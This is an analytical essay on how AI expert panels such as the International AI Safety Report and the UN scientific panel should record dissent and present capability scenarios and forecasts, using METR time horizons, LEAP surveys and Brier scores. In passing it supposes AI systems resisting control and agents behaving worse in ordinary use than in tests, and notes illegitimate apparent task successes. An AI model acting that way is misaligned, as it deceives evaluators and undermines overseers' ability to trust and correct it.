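> AI has not caused widespread job losses in the United States so far. But in June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Economists dispute how much of this gap is due to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect on earnings or hours by 2024, but it measured something different, so we can't tell whether the two countries differ. We asked *n* labour economists about 2040. If people still do many tasks better or more cheaply than AI, *a* of them expect new jobs to offset the losses. If AI does nearly all tasks more cheaply, *b* expect employment to fall substantially. They put the chance of the second case between *c* and *d*.

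An economist can now appear in both *a* and *b*, and a labour ministry can see that the long-run dispute is largely about *c* and *d*. If the dispute turned out to be about *a* and *b* instead, the ministry would know to study how labour markets adjust.

### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by replacing every "some" with a number. Among the economists in Koehler's experiment, 93% agreed with the statement on the carbon tax and 2% disagreed. On whether automation was a central reason for stagnant wages, 40% agreed and 24% disagreed. "Some economists agree, while others disagree" is true of both results. If the writers can't supply a number, or if "some" turns out to be one person, they should name the people or works they have in mind.

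The next check is whether the panel held each camp's evidence to the same standard. A simple test is to imagine the same study with the opposite result. If the reviewer would then have called it too small or too indirect, that criticism also applies to the actual study. The UN panel's warning about "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, can be applied to both camps. A company's claim that AI caused its layoffs is weak evidence for job losses, and a company's promise that its AI product will create jobs is equally weak evidence against them.

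Reviewers should also check what each camp predicted before the evidence came in, counting only predictions about the question at hand. Someone who was wrong about mathematics competitions may still be right about whether AI systems will resist control. Where there is no record, the panel can start one. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI. Before the next edition, economists who blame AI for the employment gap between these groups and economists who blame interest rates could each write down how wide they expect the gap to be in a year and what change would count against their view.

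## Recording dissent and attributing views to named experts

Some panel members may reject a finding that the rest accept, even after the panel has weighed each view by its evidence. The panel then has to decide how much of this disagreement to publish and whether to attribute views by name.

Suppose 37 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of the minister's 200 million loss at 1–4%, and the other three put it above 20%. The safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance is above 5%, so the 37 would advise against it and the three would advise adopting it. The table lists six ways to report this disagreement, from weakest to strongest.

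| Form | What the minister reads | What it adds | What it costs the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Members need not endorse every point | Somebody may disagree about something | Almost nothing |
| Unnamed experts | Some experts think the risk is much higher | This finding is in dispute | A sentence that critics can call vague |
| Footnote | Three of 40 members put the chance above 20% | How many disagree, and by how much | Negotiation over each note |
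| Signed dissent | A page by the three, with names and reasons | Who disagrees and why | Exposure of the three, and time to write a reply |
| Recorded vote | 37 to 3, with all 40 names | Where the silent members stand | Exposure of everyone, and a fixed text to vote on |
| Minority report | A second assessment | What follows if the panel's whole approach is wrong | Months of work, and a rival to its own report |

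The footnote is the most efficient option for the minister, because one line shows that members' estimates fall on both sides of the 5% threshold and that few members dissent. Naming the three dissenters matters if they are the panel's only specialists on the subject or work for a company with a stake in the answer. A minority report is worthwhile only when members reject the whole approach, since a government without its own experts can't easily choose between two rival reports.

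Panels rely on disclaimers because unanimity is rare. If each of 40 members has a 5% chance of rejecting any given finding, independently of the others, all 40 will accept it 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Of 100 findings, about 87 would have at least one opponent. A one-sentence disclaimer covers all 87, but readers can't tell from it which findings were disputed.

### The dissent in the 2024 interim report

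The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out how the *International AI Safety Report* handles dissent. The chair tries to reach consensus with the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. If that fails, the chair decides. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

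Under the procedures, a nominee who objects to a sentence can have the objection printed, but the writers and senior advisers have no such right. Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who disagree publicly about catastrophic risk, were all senior advisers to the interim report. If they objected to a sentence, they would have to persuade the chair or rely on the disclaimer.

The rule led to a printed dissent in May 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for later editions to assess generative AI's effects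 on information, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory remedies as well as technical ones. He also considered the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

Seoighe didn't dispute any finding in either note, such as by writing that a risk was less likely than the report suggested or that a study was weak. An official who read both would learn that one of 32 nominees disliked the tone and the scope. Yet the 75 contributors wrote in the same report that they still disagreed on major questions, and the dissent page doesn't identify any of them.

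It isn't clear whose views the notes express. According to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Seoighe, the deputy head of the funding agency Research Ireland, described his role as a conduit connecting Ireland's AI experts, so he may have been summarising what several of them told him. Anyone who signs a dissent should state in it whether they speak for anyone else.

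Printing a request lets readers check what happened to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved further from Seoighe's second request when they narrowed the scope to emerging risks and left human rights and fairness to other assessments.

The January 2025 edition followed the same procedures, according to the UK government (2025), and the public notice on Bengio and colleagues' procedures still mentioned dissenting views in July 2025. But neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" page in its contents. Perhaps all the members were satisfied with the text, or the chair edited it until they were, or nobody wanted to be named. Stating how many members were offered the option of recording a dissenting view, and how many used it, would at least show that they had been asked.

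Both the interim report and the 2025 edition carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any individual writer or adviser. Read literally, this means that Bengio, the Chair, did not hold the views in a report for which he had "ultimate responsibility". The 2026 disclaimer changes the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate but still does not show who disagrees about what.

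Countries can also drop out. The 2025 edition names an American nominee from the Department of Commerce, but the 2026 list of nominating countries omits the United States without giving a reason, so an official could take the absence as an objection to the science, to the project or to international bodies in general.

### The chair's note of January 2025

Drafting of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shared early test results from a new model, o3. Bengio added a note in his own name before the key findings instead of reopening a text by 96 people.

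In the note, Bengio, who chaired the report, wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He said that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers using the risk assessments to remember that AI had gained capabilities since drafting ended. He added that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information on how o3 handled open-ended work in the real world.

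The note shows what a named author can contribute to a collective text, even though it isn't a dissent. Bengio could write it quickly because nobody else had to agree to it. He could also admit that he had been wrong, which is hard to do on behalf of 96 people.

However, only the chair could comment on the late evidence. A contributor who thought that such tests exaggerate what models can do had nowhere to say so, and some readers will have mistaken the chair's opinion for the group's because of where it appeared. A panel that lets its chair comment on late evidence should offer the same space to any member who interprets that evidence differently.

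### Rules for the UN panel

Four months before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed rules for it in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under their proposal, 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority of the council, or 27 states. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed. The experts would have to reach consensus on the report, and to make this easier they would include "all credible positions" on an issue.

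Morse and colleagues compare the states' footnotes to treaty reservations, in which a country joins a treaty but declines to accept a particular paragraph. The main advantage of the footnotes is speed, because no single government could hold up a yearly report. In the climate panel, one government can cause such a delay because governments approve the summary by consensus.

But this design gives the right of dissent mostly to governments, when it should go to the experts. If a government uses a footnote to reject a finding about surveillance, readers learn more about that government's politics than about the evidence. Yet 27 states could rewrite a scientific finding, and the experts who wrote it could not object in a footnote. The rule about credible positions protects a minority of experts only if the majority finds the minority's position credible.

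The General Assembly gave governments no such power over the UN panel's findings, but it also left the panel's procedures open. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the procedures themselves.

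Neither the disclaimer in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July 2026 report nor the panel's FAQ explains how a member can record a disagreement. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". If so, at least one member disagrees with at least one finding, but readers can't tell who disagrees or with which finding.

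Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, was franker at a General Assembly briefing on 19 June, transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She told governments that "consensus has a cost", because 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that they should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that brilliant people don't agree easily, but that their brilliance makes disagreement "more precise". A panel could publish such precise disagreements.

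Her remark about the floor is useful because it shows which way she thinks the compromise distorted the report. But it is one member's view, and a colleague who found the text alarmist would have called it the ceiling. Seoighe made a similar complaint about the other report.

Critics outside the panel have asked it to publish what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this request in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, where they called the report a "smoothed broad consensus". After the panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns. They also thought the panel had mistaken a failure of corporate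 oversight for a problem of AI alignment.

Some of the 40 members may share that view, but the press release gives no breakdown of their opinions. It quotes two members by name. Bengio questioned how companies train AI agents, and Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already have practices the field can adapt, though these may not be enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have included signed comments like these in the brief itself to show which explanation each member found more convincing.

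### Dissent in other fields

The best-known dissent in an official assessment concerned Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the estimate's summary, writing that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. The bureau relied on specialists at the Department of Energy, who thought some aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were poorly suited to enriching uranium. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

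The public version of the estimate stated only that "some" believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not know that "some" included the government's own experts on enrichment. This is the strongest argument for naming dissenters when their expertise is relevant to the question.

Where a dissent appears in a report also matters. The bureau's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were in an annex, and President Bush repeated the claim in a speech in January 2003. A White House official later said that neither Bush nor his national security adviser had read the footnotes.

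Dissenters aren't always right, but people remember the dissents that turned out to be correct, which makes dissenters seem right more often than they are. The same bureau accepted the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In a 2004 report, a US National Research Council committee found that the evidence did not show whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns raise or lower crime. The political scientist James Q. Wilson dissented because he thought the evidence showed that these laws reduced murders, but most later research has pointed the other way. The committee printed his dissent with a reply, so readers could see that the two sides had judged the same studies differently.

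EU law requires the European Food Safety Authority to record minority opinions. When its experts reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, in 2010, they kept the existing safe daily limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member thought recent studies raised enough doubt that the limit should be temporary. In 2015 the authority set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms, and in 2023 it cut this by a factor of 20,000. Companies and regulators that read the minority opinion had five years' warning that the limit might change.

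The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates. In August 2025, four members wanted a quarter-point cut, four wanted no change, and Alan Taylor wanted a half-point cut. In a second vote, Taylor backed the quarter-point cut, which passed 5–4. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that such splits help to predict later rate changes, so investors can learn more from the votes than from the decision alone.

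Votes work well for a committee that decides on a single number. An AI panel would first have to fix the wording of each finding, and could do this only for its key findings. A vote also shows who objects without showing why. The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations recorded that Paraguay and the United States voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

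### How readers react to a split panel

Derek Koehler's experiment with a panel of economists suggests that showing readers one comment from each side makes a strong consensus look weaker. Other experiments show that readers also dislike disagreement between experts. Michael Smithson reported in 1999 that most people prefer two experts who agree on a vague estimate to two who give precise but different ones, even when the information is otherwise equivalent.

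Professionals react this way too. In 2011, Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some cases experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in others each group of experts gave a different exact figure. The insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when the experts disagreed, but less for fires. The minister might react more strongly to "37 members say 3% and three say 20%" than to "between 3% and 20%", although the first is more informative.

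In a 2017 survey of Americans, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people with less education were the most likely to blame expert disagreement on incompetence, while those who thought they knew the subject well tended to blame bias. The most educated more often blamed the complexity of the subject. A panel should therefore print the reason for a disagreement beside the numbers, because readers will otherwise supply their own explanations.

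These studies provide a good argument against attaching a dissent to every finding, but they don't justify hiding a real disagreement. Readers who trust a panel more when it conceals its disagreements are trusting it for a bad reason, and they may lose that trust if a dissenter later talks to a newspaper.

### Pressure on members and stubborn minorities

Experts who dissent by name may risk their safety or income. Some nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* are civil servants, who may need permission to contradict their government. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The European Central Bank doesn't publish individual votes, partly to protect national governors from pressure at home. A panel can offer similar protection by publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons without names, but readers then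 can't check the dissenters' expertise or interests. Dissenters should be able to choose whether to be named, and an anonymous note should at least give their field and whether they work for a government or an AI company.

Publishing a panel's discussions would be a mistake, although Tucker and colleagues ask for "records of deliberation" as well as visible disagreement. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the US Federal Reserve became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings after it agreed in 1993 to release the transcripts. A panel needs members to try out objections that they may later drop, so it should publish the dissents that remain at the end.

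A consensus rule gives a report's most stubborn members more power than a right to dissent does, though some scientists fear the opposite. If every member has to accept a sentence, the group will tend to revise it until the last objector will sign, which can produce wording as vague as "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Once members can dissent, the majority can keep a precise sentence and offer the objector a page to explain their disagreement. A member can still threaten to dissent to win concessions, and industry groups could encourage members to do so, as they once promoted climate sceptics in newspapers. Limiting the length of dissents and printing a reply make such threats less effective.

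A workable rule would cover only key findings and give any contributor, including writers and senior advisers, up to 300 words. The dissenters would have to name the sentence they reject, give their own version, cite evidence and state what would change their minds. The panel would print a short notice beside the finding, because few officials will look in an appendix. For the minister's 200 million loss, with invented reasons, it might read:

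> Thirty-seven of the 40 members accept this estimate of 1–4%. Three put the chance above 20% because they expect AI agents to behave worse in ordinary use than in tests. They would lower their estimate if independent testers found no such difference in a year of unannounced trials. Their signed statement and the majority's reply follow this chapter.

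## Presenting future capabilities as scenarios or as forecasts

Panel members often disagree most about what AI systems will be able to do in a few years. A panel can present the possibilities as scenarios, which describe whole futures, or as forecasts, which give probabilities or dates for particular events. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* contains both, and by the end of 2026 readers could compare some of them with what had happened.

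### The four OECD scenarios

Bengio and colleagues took their scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Task length in the table is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the best AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed path of task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
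|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators, often with little supervision | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
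| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Over a month | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each day in the table means 24 hours of work, because *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) stops extrapolating at 43,830 minutes, described as roughly one month. The 24 days under "progress continues" are therefore 576 hours, or about 14 working weeks.

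Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature up to October 2025, interviewed nine researchers and revised the scenarios after comments from an OECD expert group. They rated AI systems on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the scenario where progress stalls, the scores stay there. In the one where it accelerates, seven abilities reach 5 and the two physical ones reach 4. The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, so the paper adds eight variants in which those relative rates change, such as one with a "forgetful AI" that reasons well but can't learn on the job.

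The scenarios do not provide independent support for the report that uses them, because Bengio, one of the nine researchers interviewed, chairs the report, and six of the others were its senior advisers.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, and Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because the future is too uncertain. But the OECD paper does give some information about likelihood, because it reports what performance the nine researchers interviewed expected in 2030. Their answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", though some also found a stall plausible and some found acceleration plausible. The four descriptions in the 2026 report omit this, so a minister who reads only those descriptions has no reason to think the two middle scenarios are more likely than the outer ones.

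### What happened to "progress stalls"

The task lengths are based on measurements by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The result is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate. This measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

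By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The four-hour ceiling in the "progress stalls" scenario was exceeded almost immediately. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its list on 20 February 2026, the same month the report and the OECD paper came out. METR's current figure for that model is about 12 hours, corrected from about 14.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that such estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, but even six hours would exceed the scenario's ceiling.

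Progress was also faster than on the other three paths. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks with 80% reliability. By May 2026, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which is 2.8 doublings in nine months. That increase would have taken about 20 months under "progress continues" and 18 months under "progress accelerates". Even if the Mythos figure is twice the true value, the smaller increase would have taken a year under "progress accelerates".

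One reason is that every path started from a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, had already noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, just over four months, compared with 165 days using the older set of tasks.

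This is not enough to conclude that the accelerating scenario is coming true. METR's tasks are well specified, and a computer can score most of them. Ordinary work is messier, and agents do worse on messy tasks. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. The OECD scenarios also cover robots, social skills and memory, and parts of the "progress stalls" scenario may still be accurate for those areas in 2030.

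But a ministry can no longer use the scenario to check whether a plan would still make sense if progress were slow, which is its main purpose. For software, the ministry would be planning for systems weaker than those already on sale. Progress could still stall, but at the level of late 2026, which for software is already well on the way to the 48 hours in "progress slows". A panel can keep such a scenario usable by defining it relative to the latest measurement, for example as "no further improvement after December 2026", and by updating the starting point between editions.

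### Should scenarios come with odds?

Climate scientists have also argued about whether to present scenarios or forecasts. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future emissions and deliberately gave no probabilities. Its 2001 assessment combined them with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely the outcomes are, and that if the experts don't estimate the probabilities, readers will do so with less knowledge.

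Readers can assign very different probabilities to values within the same range. A reader who treats every value between 1.4 and 5.8 °C as equally likely will put the chance of more than 4.7 °C at 25%. The chance falls to 12.5% for a reader who thinks the middle of the range is most likely and that the chances decline steadily to zero at both ends.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations. Emissions depend on what people decide about families, technology and politics, and there are no comparable past centuries in which to count how often people made each choice. They concluded that probabilities assigned by experts would hide the uncertainty by making opinions look like measurements.

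A government that is deciding whether to restrict the training of large AI models learns nothing from "There is a 30% chance that governments will restrict training", because the outcome depends partly on its own decision. It is more useful to give separate odds for each decision, such as the chance of rapid progress with restrictions and without them. Other things that determine the pace of AI, such as whether larger models will keep improving, are outside the government's control. For these, a panel can use expert judgement, as long as it labels it as such.

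Schneider's worry about readers proved justified. In 2011, climate researchers published four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world with no climate policy and heavy use of coal, and many later studies called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They wrote that current policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming, rather than the nearly 5 °C expected under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1% and that the pathway was still useful for studying the period up to 2050.

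The two sides were partly talking about different periods, so both could be right. But someone reading about flood damage in 2100 under "business as usual" would have mistaken a high-end case for the expected one. An AI panel should expect readers to make the same mistake with a scenario called "progress continues", because that name also sounds like the default.

Leaving out the odds can also change a decision. In an example with invented figures, the minister's safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of a 200 million loss is above 5%, and that chance depends on the scenario.

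| Scenario | Chance of the loss in that scenario | Odds if the reader treats all four alike | Odds from a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 0.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Progress slows | 2% | 25% | 45% |
| Progress continues | 6% | 25% | 30% |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| **Overall chance of the loss** | | **7.1%** | **3.8%** |

A minister who treats the four scenarios as equally likely will pay for the safeguard, but would not if given the panel's odds. Equal weighting also makes the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind the writers included. Progress slows or stops in two of the OECD's four scenarios, which would make the chance of that 50%. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios into three paths for AI progress, only one of which is a slowdown, so weighting the paths equally would give 33%.

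Scenarios without probabilities are still useful for finding measures that work in any future. A safeguard that costs 100,000 pays for itself if the probability of the harm it prevents is above 0.05%, so it is worth buying even if progress stalls, and the minister doesn't need a probability estimate to decide. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, published by an earlier UK government, describes scenarios as a way to find "a resilient course of action". Scenarios also make people think through futures they consider unlikely, which a single forecast does not. A panel that can't agree on probabilities can publish scenarios without them for these uses, but it should tell readers not to treat the scenarios as equally likely.

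### Forecasts from a standing panel

The forecasts in the 2026 report come mainly from LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts take part. For a quantity such as a test score, each person gives a middle estimate, which they think the result is as likely to be above as below, and usually a low and a high estimate as well.

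Most LEAP questions resolve when someone publishes a number, such as a benchmark score or AI's share of electricity use. Where no such number exists, LEAP asks forecasters to predict what the panel's members will say when the question comes due. This makes almost any question answerable, but the forecast may then reflect the panel's expected opinion rather than the outcome itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. The online post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. An answer of 25% for rapid progress could therefore come from someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter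 of the members to call it rapid, or from someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and that everyone will recognise it. The institute then revised its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The same critic also complained that the "slow" scenario already described very capable AI, which left no suitable choice for anyone who expected less.

#### The FrontierMath forecast

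FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which take specialists hours or days. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite LEAP forecasts in which the median expert gave even odds that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on it by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Half of the experts therefore thought 75% by 2030 was at least as likely as not. The best models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and GPT-5 later reached about 25%.

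A reported score of 88% by July 2026 appears to beat both forecasts, the second by more than three years. Before counting it, a panel has to check that the score covers the same problems as the forecasts. According to Our World in Data, the original benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4. LEAP's paper defines near-complete success by the score on Tiers 1 to 3. Bengio and colleagues describe the forecast as being about "undergraduate-level" problems, which would suggest only the easier ones. However, their technical supplement puts about three quarters of the problems at graduate level or above. The benchmark also has more than one version, and Epoch AI labels the first as old in the page title *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

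A panel can work out how much this matters. If the 88% is from Tier 4, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because a model that solves most of the hardest problems should do at least as well on the easier ones. If it is from a corrected version of Tiers 1 to 3, the forecasts were probably still too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share of problems with errors. Even if the new version replaced that tenth and the model would have failed all the originals, it would have scored at least 78% on the old version (255 right answers minus 29, out of 290 private problems). Only a score on a selection of easier problems would leave the question open. The forecasts were therefore very likely too low, but the panel should print the tier and version beside the score so that readers don't have to work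 this out.

#### Other results so far

By May, Mythos had almost reached the task length forecast for the end of 2026, so that forecast was also too low or soon would be. Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, as well. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

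These errors are all in the same direction, partly because of when forecasts can be checked. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low at any time before then, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030 is over. This also applies to the LEAP experts' forecasts that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and use 7% of the country's electricity. The fairest test is to count only questions whose closing date has passed.

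### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 70%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their squared errors, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an average of 0.21 by saying 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but 0.30 by saying 100%.

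In 2025, for example, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved. If this happens, the median forecast will score 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts, who gave more than 81%, will score below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter, who gave less than 30%, will score above 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the median forecast will score 0.36. One question can't show who is the better forecaster, but after 50 such questions a panel would know more about whose judgement to trust.

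#### How a panel could score itself

An assessment panel could score its own statements in the same way, but few in past reports qualify. Nobody could score "anything from slow to extremely rapid", for example. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027, with 80% reliability, "if this trend continues". The trend sped up instead, and systems reached that level early. A strict scorer would have to discard the statement because its condition was not met, even though it turned out to be useful advice.

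The panel can start attaching probabilities to its findings in the next edition. It shouldn't add them to old findings, because its members now know the outcomes. It would pick about 20 findings that somebody can check within two years, fix the wording, closing date and judge for each, and have each member write down a probability before publication. Where the text uses "likely" or "unlikely", the members' median probability should fall inside the range printed beside the word. The following edition would list all of these findings with their outcomes and scores, including those that scored badly.

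A panel's score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. Someone who is perfectly calibrated on 70% questions will average 0.21, while someone answering easy questions at 95% will average about 0.05. A simple rule, such as "the recent trend will continue", makes a good comparison. If the experts can't do better than that rule, the report should just print the trend. The panel should also expect its errors to be correlated. If AI improves faster than its members thought, they will be wrong about coding, mathematics and cyberattacks all at once, and 20 questions will provide much less evidence than they seem to.

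#### Errors in both directions

The largest set of forecasts that can now be checked comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts both expected AI to take longer to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad than it did. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts.

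Earlier forecasts may have erred in the other direction. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred (cited in Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

An individual forecaster can also be wrong in both directions within months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put full automation of AI research later than the author had previously expected, partly because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. A later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that several new models in a row had beaten the author's expectations.

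Since 2022, most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities have been underestimates, and a panel should tell its readers so. Shifting every expert forecast earlier by a fixed amount would be risky, because forecasters may already have adjusted for their past mistakes. It is better to widen the range to allow for faster progress and to check the forecasts more often.

### Formats that combine the two

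A panel can assign a probability to each scenario, as in the table of losses, so that the minister gets both a description of what could happen and an estimate of how likely it is. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the scenarios can't overlap and have to include one for "none of these". The OECD scenarios would need revising first, because two of them fit a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stalls.

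#### Ranges with percentiles

For a quantity or a date, percentiles take up less space than scenarios. LEAP's median expert put the 25th percentile for the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030 at 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share will be at least that high. A labour ministry can use 9% as a cautious minimum and the median of 18% as the central case.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the LEAP experts' conditional median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, with a 25th percentile of 2039 and a 75th percentile of 2065. Leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its forecasters' dates have become slightly earlier. These groups use different definitions, so the figures can't settle who is right, but they show that informed opinion about the date still spans decades.

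Readers can easily misinterpret a chart of percentiles. The bands on LEAP's charts show the spread of the experts' middle estimates, and the paper warns that they are not confidence intervals. If all the experts gave the same middle estimate but each was very unsure of it, the band would shrink to a line, which a hurried official would mistake for near certainty. Summaries can also mislead. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a short post about one LEAP survey gave a very different impression from the full report. A panel should therefore put the range in the summary as well as in the chapter.

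#### Trends with break conditions

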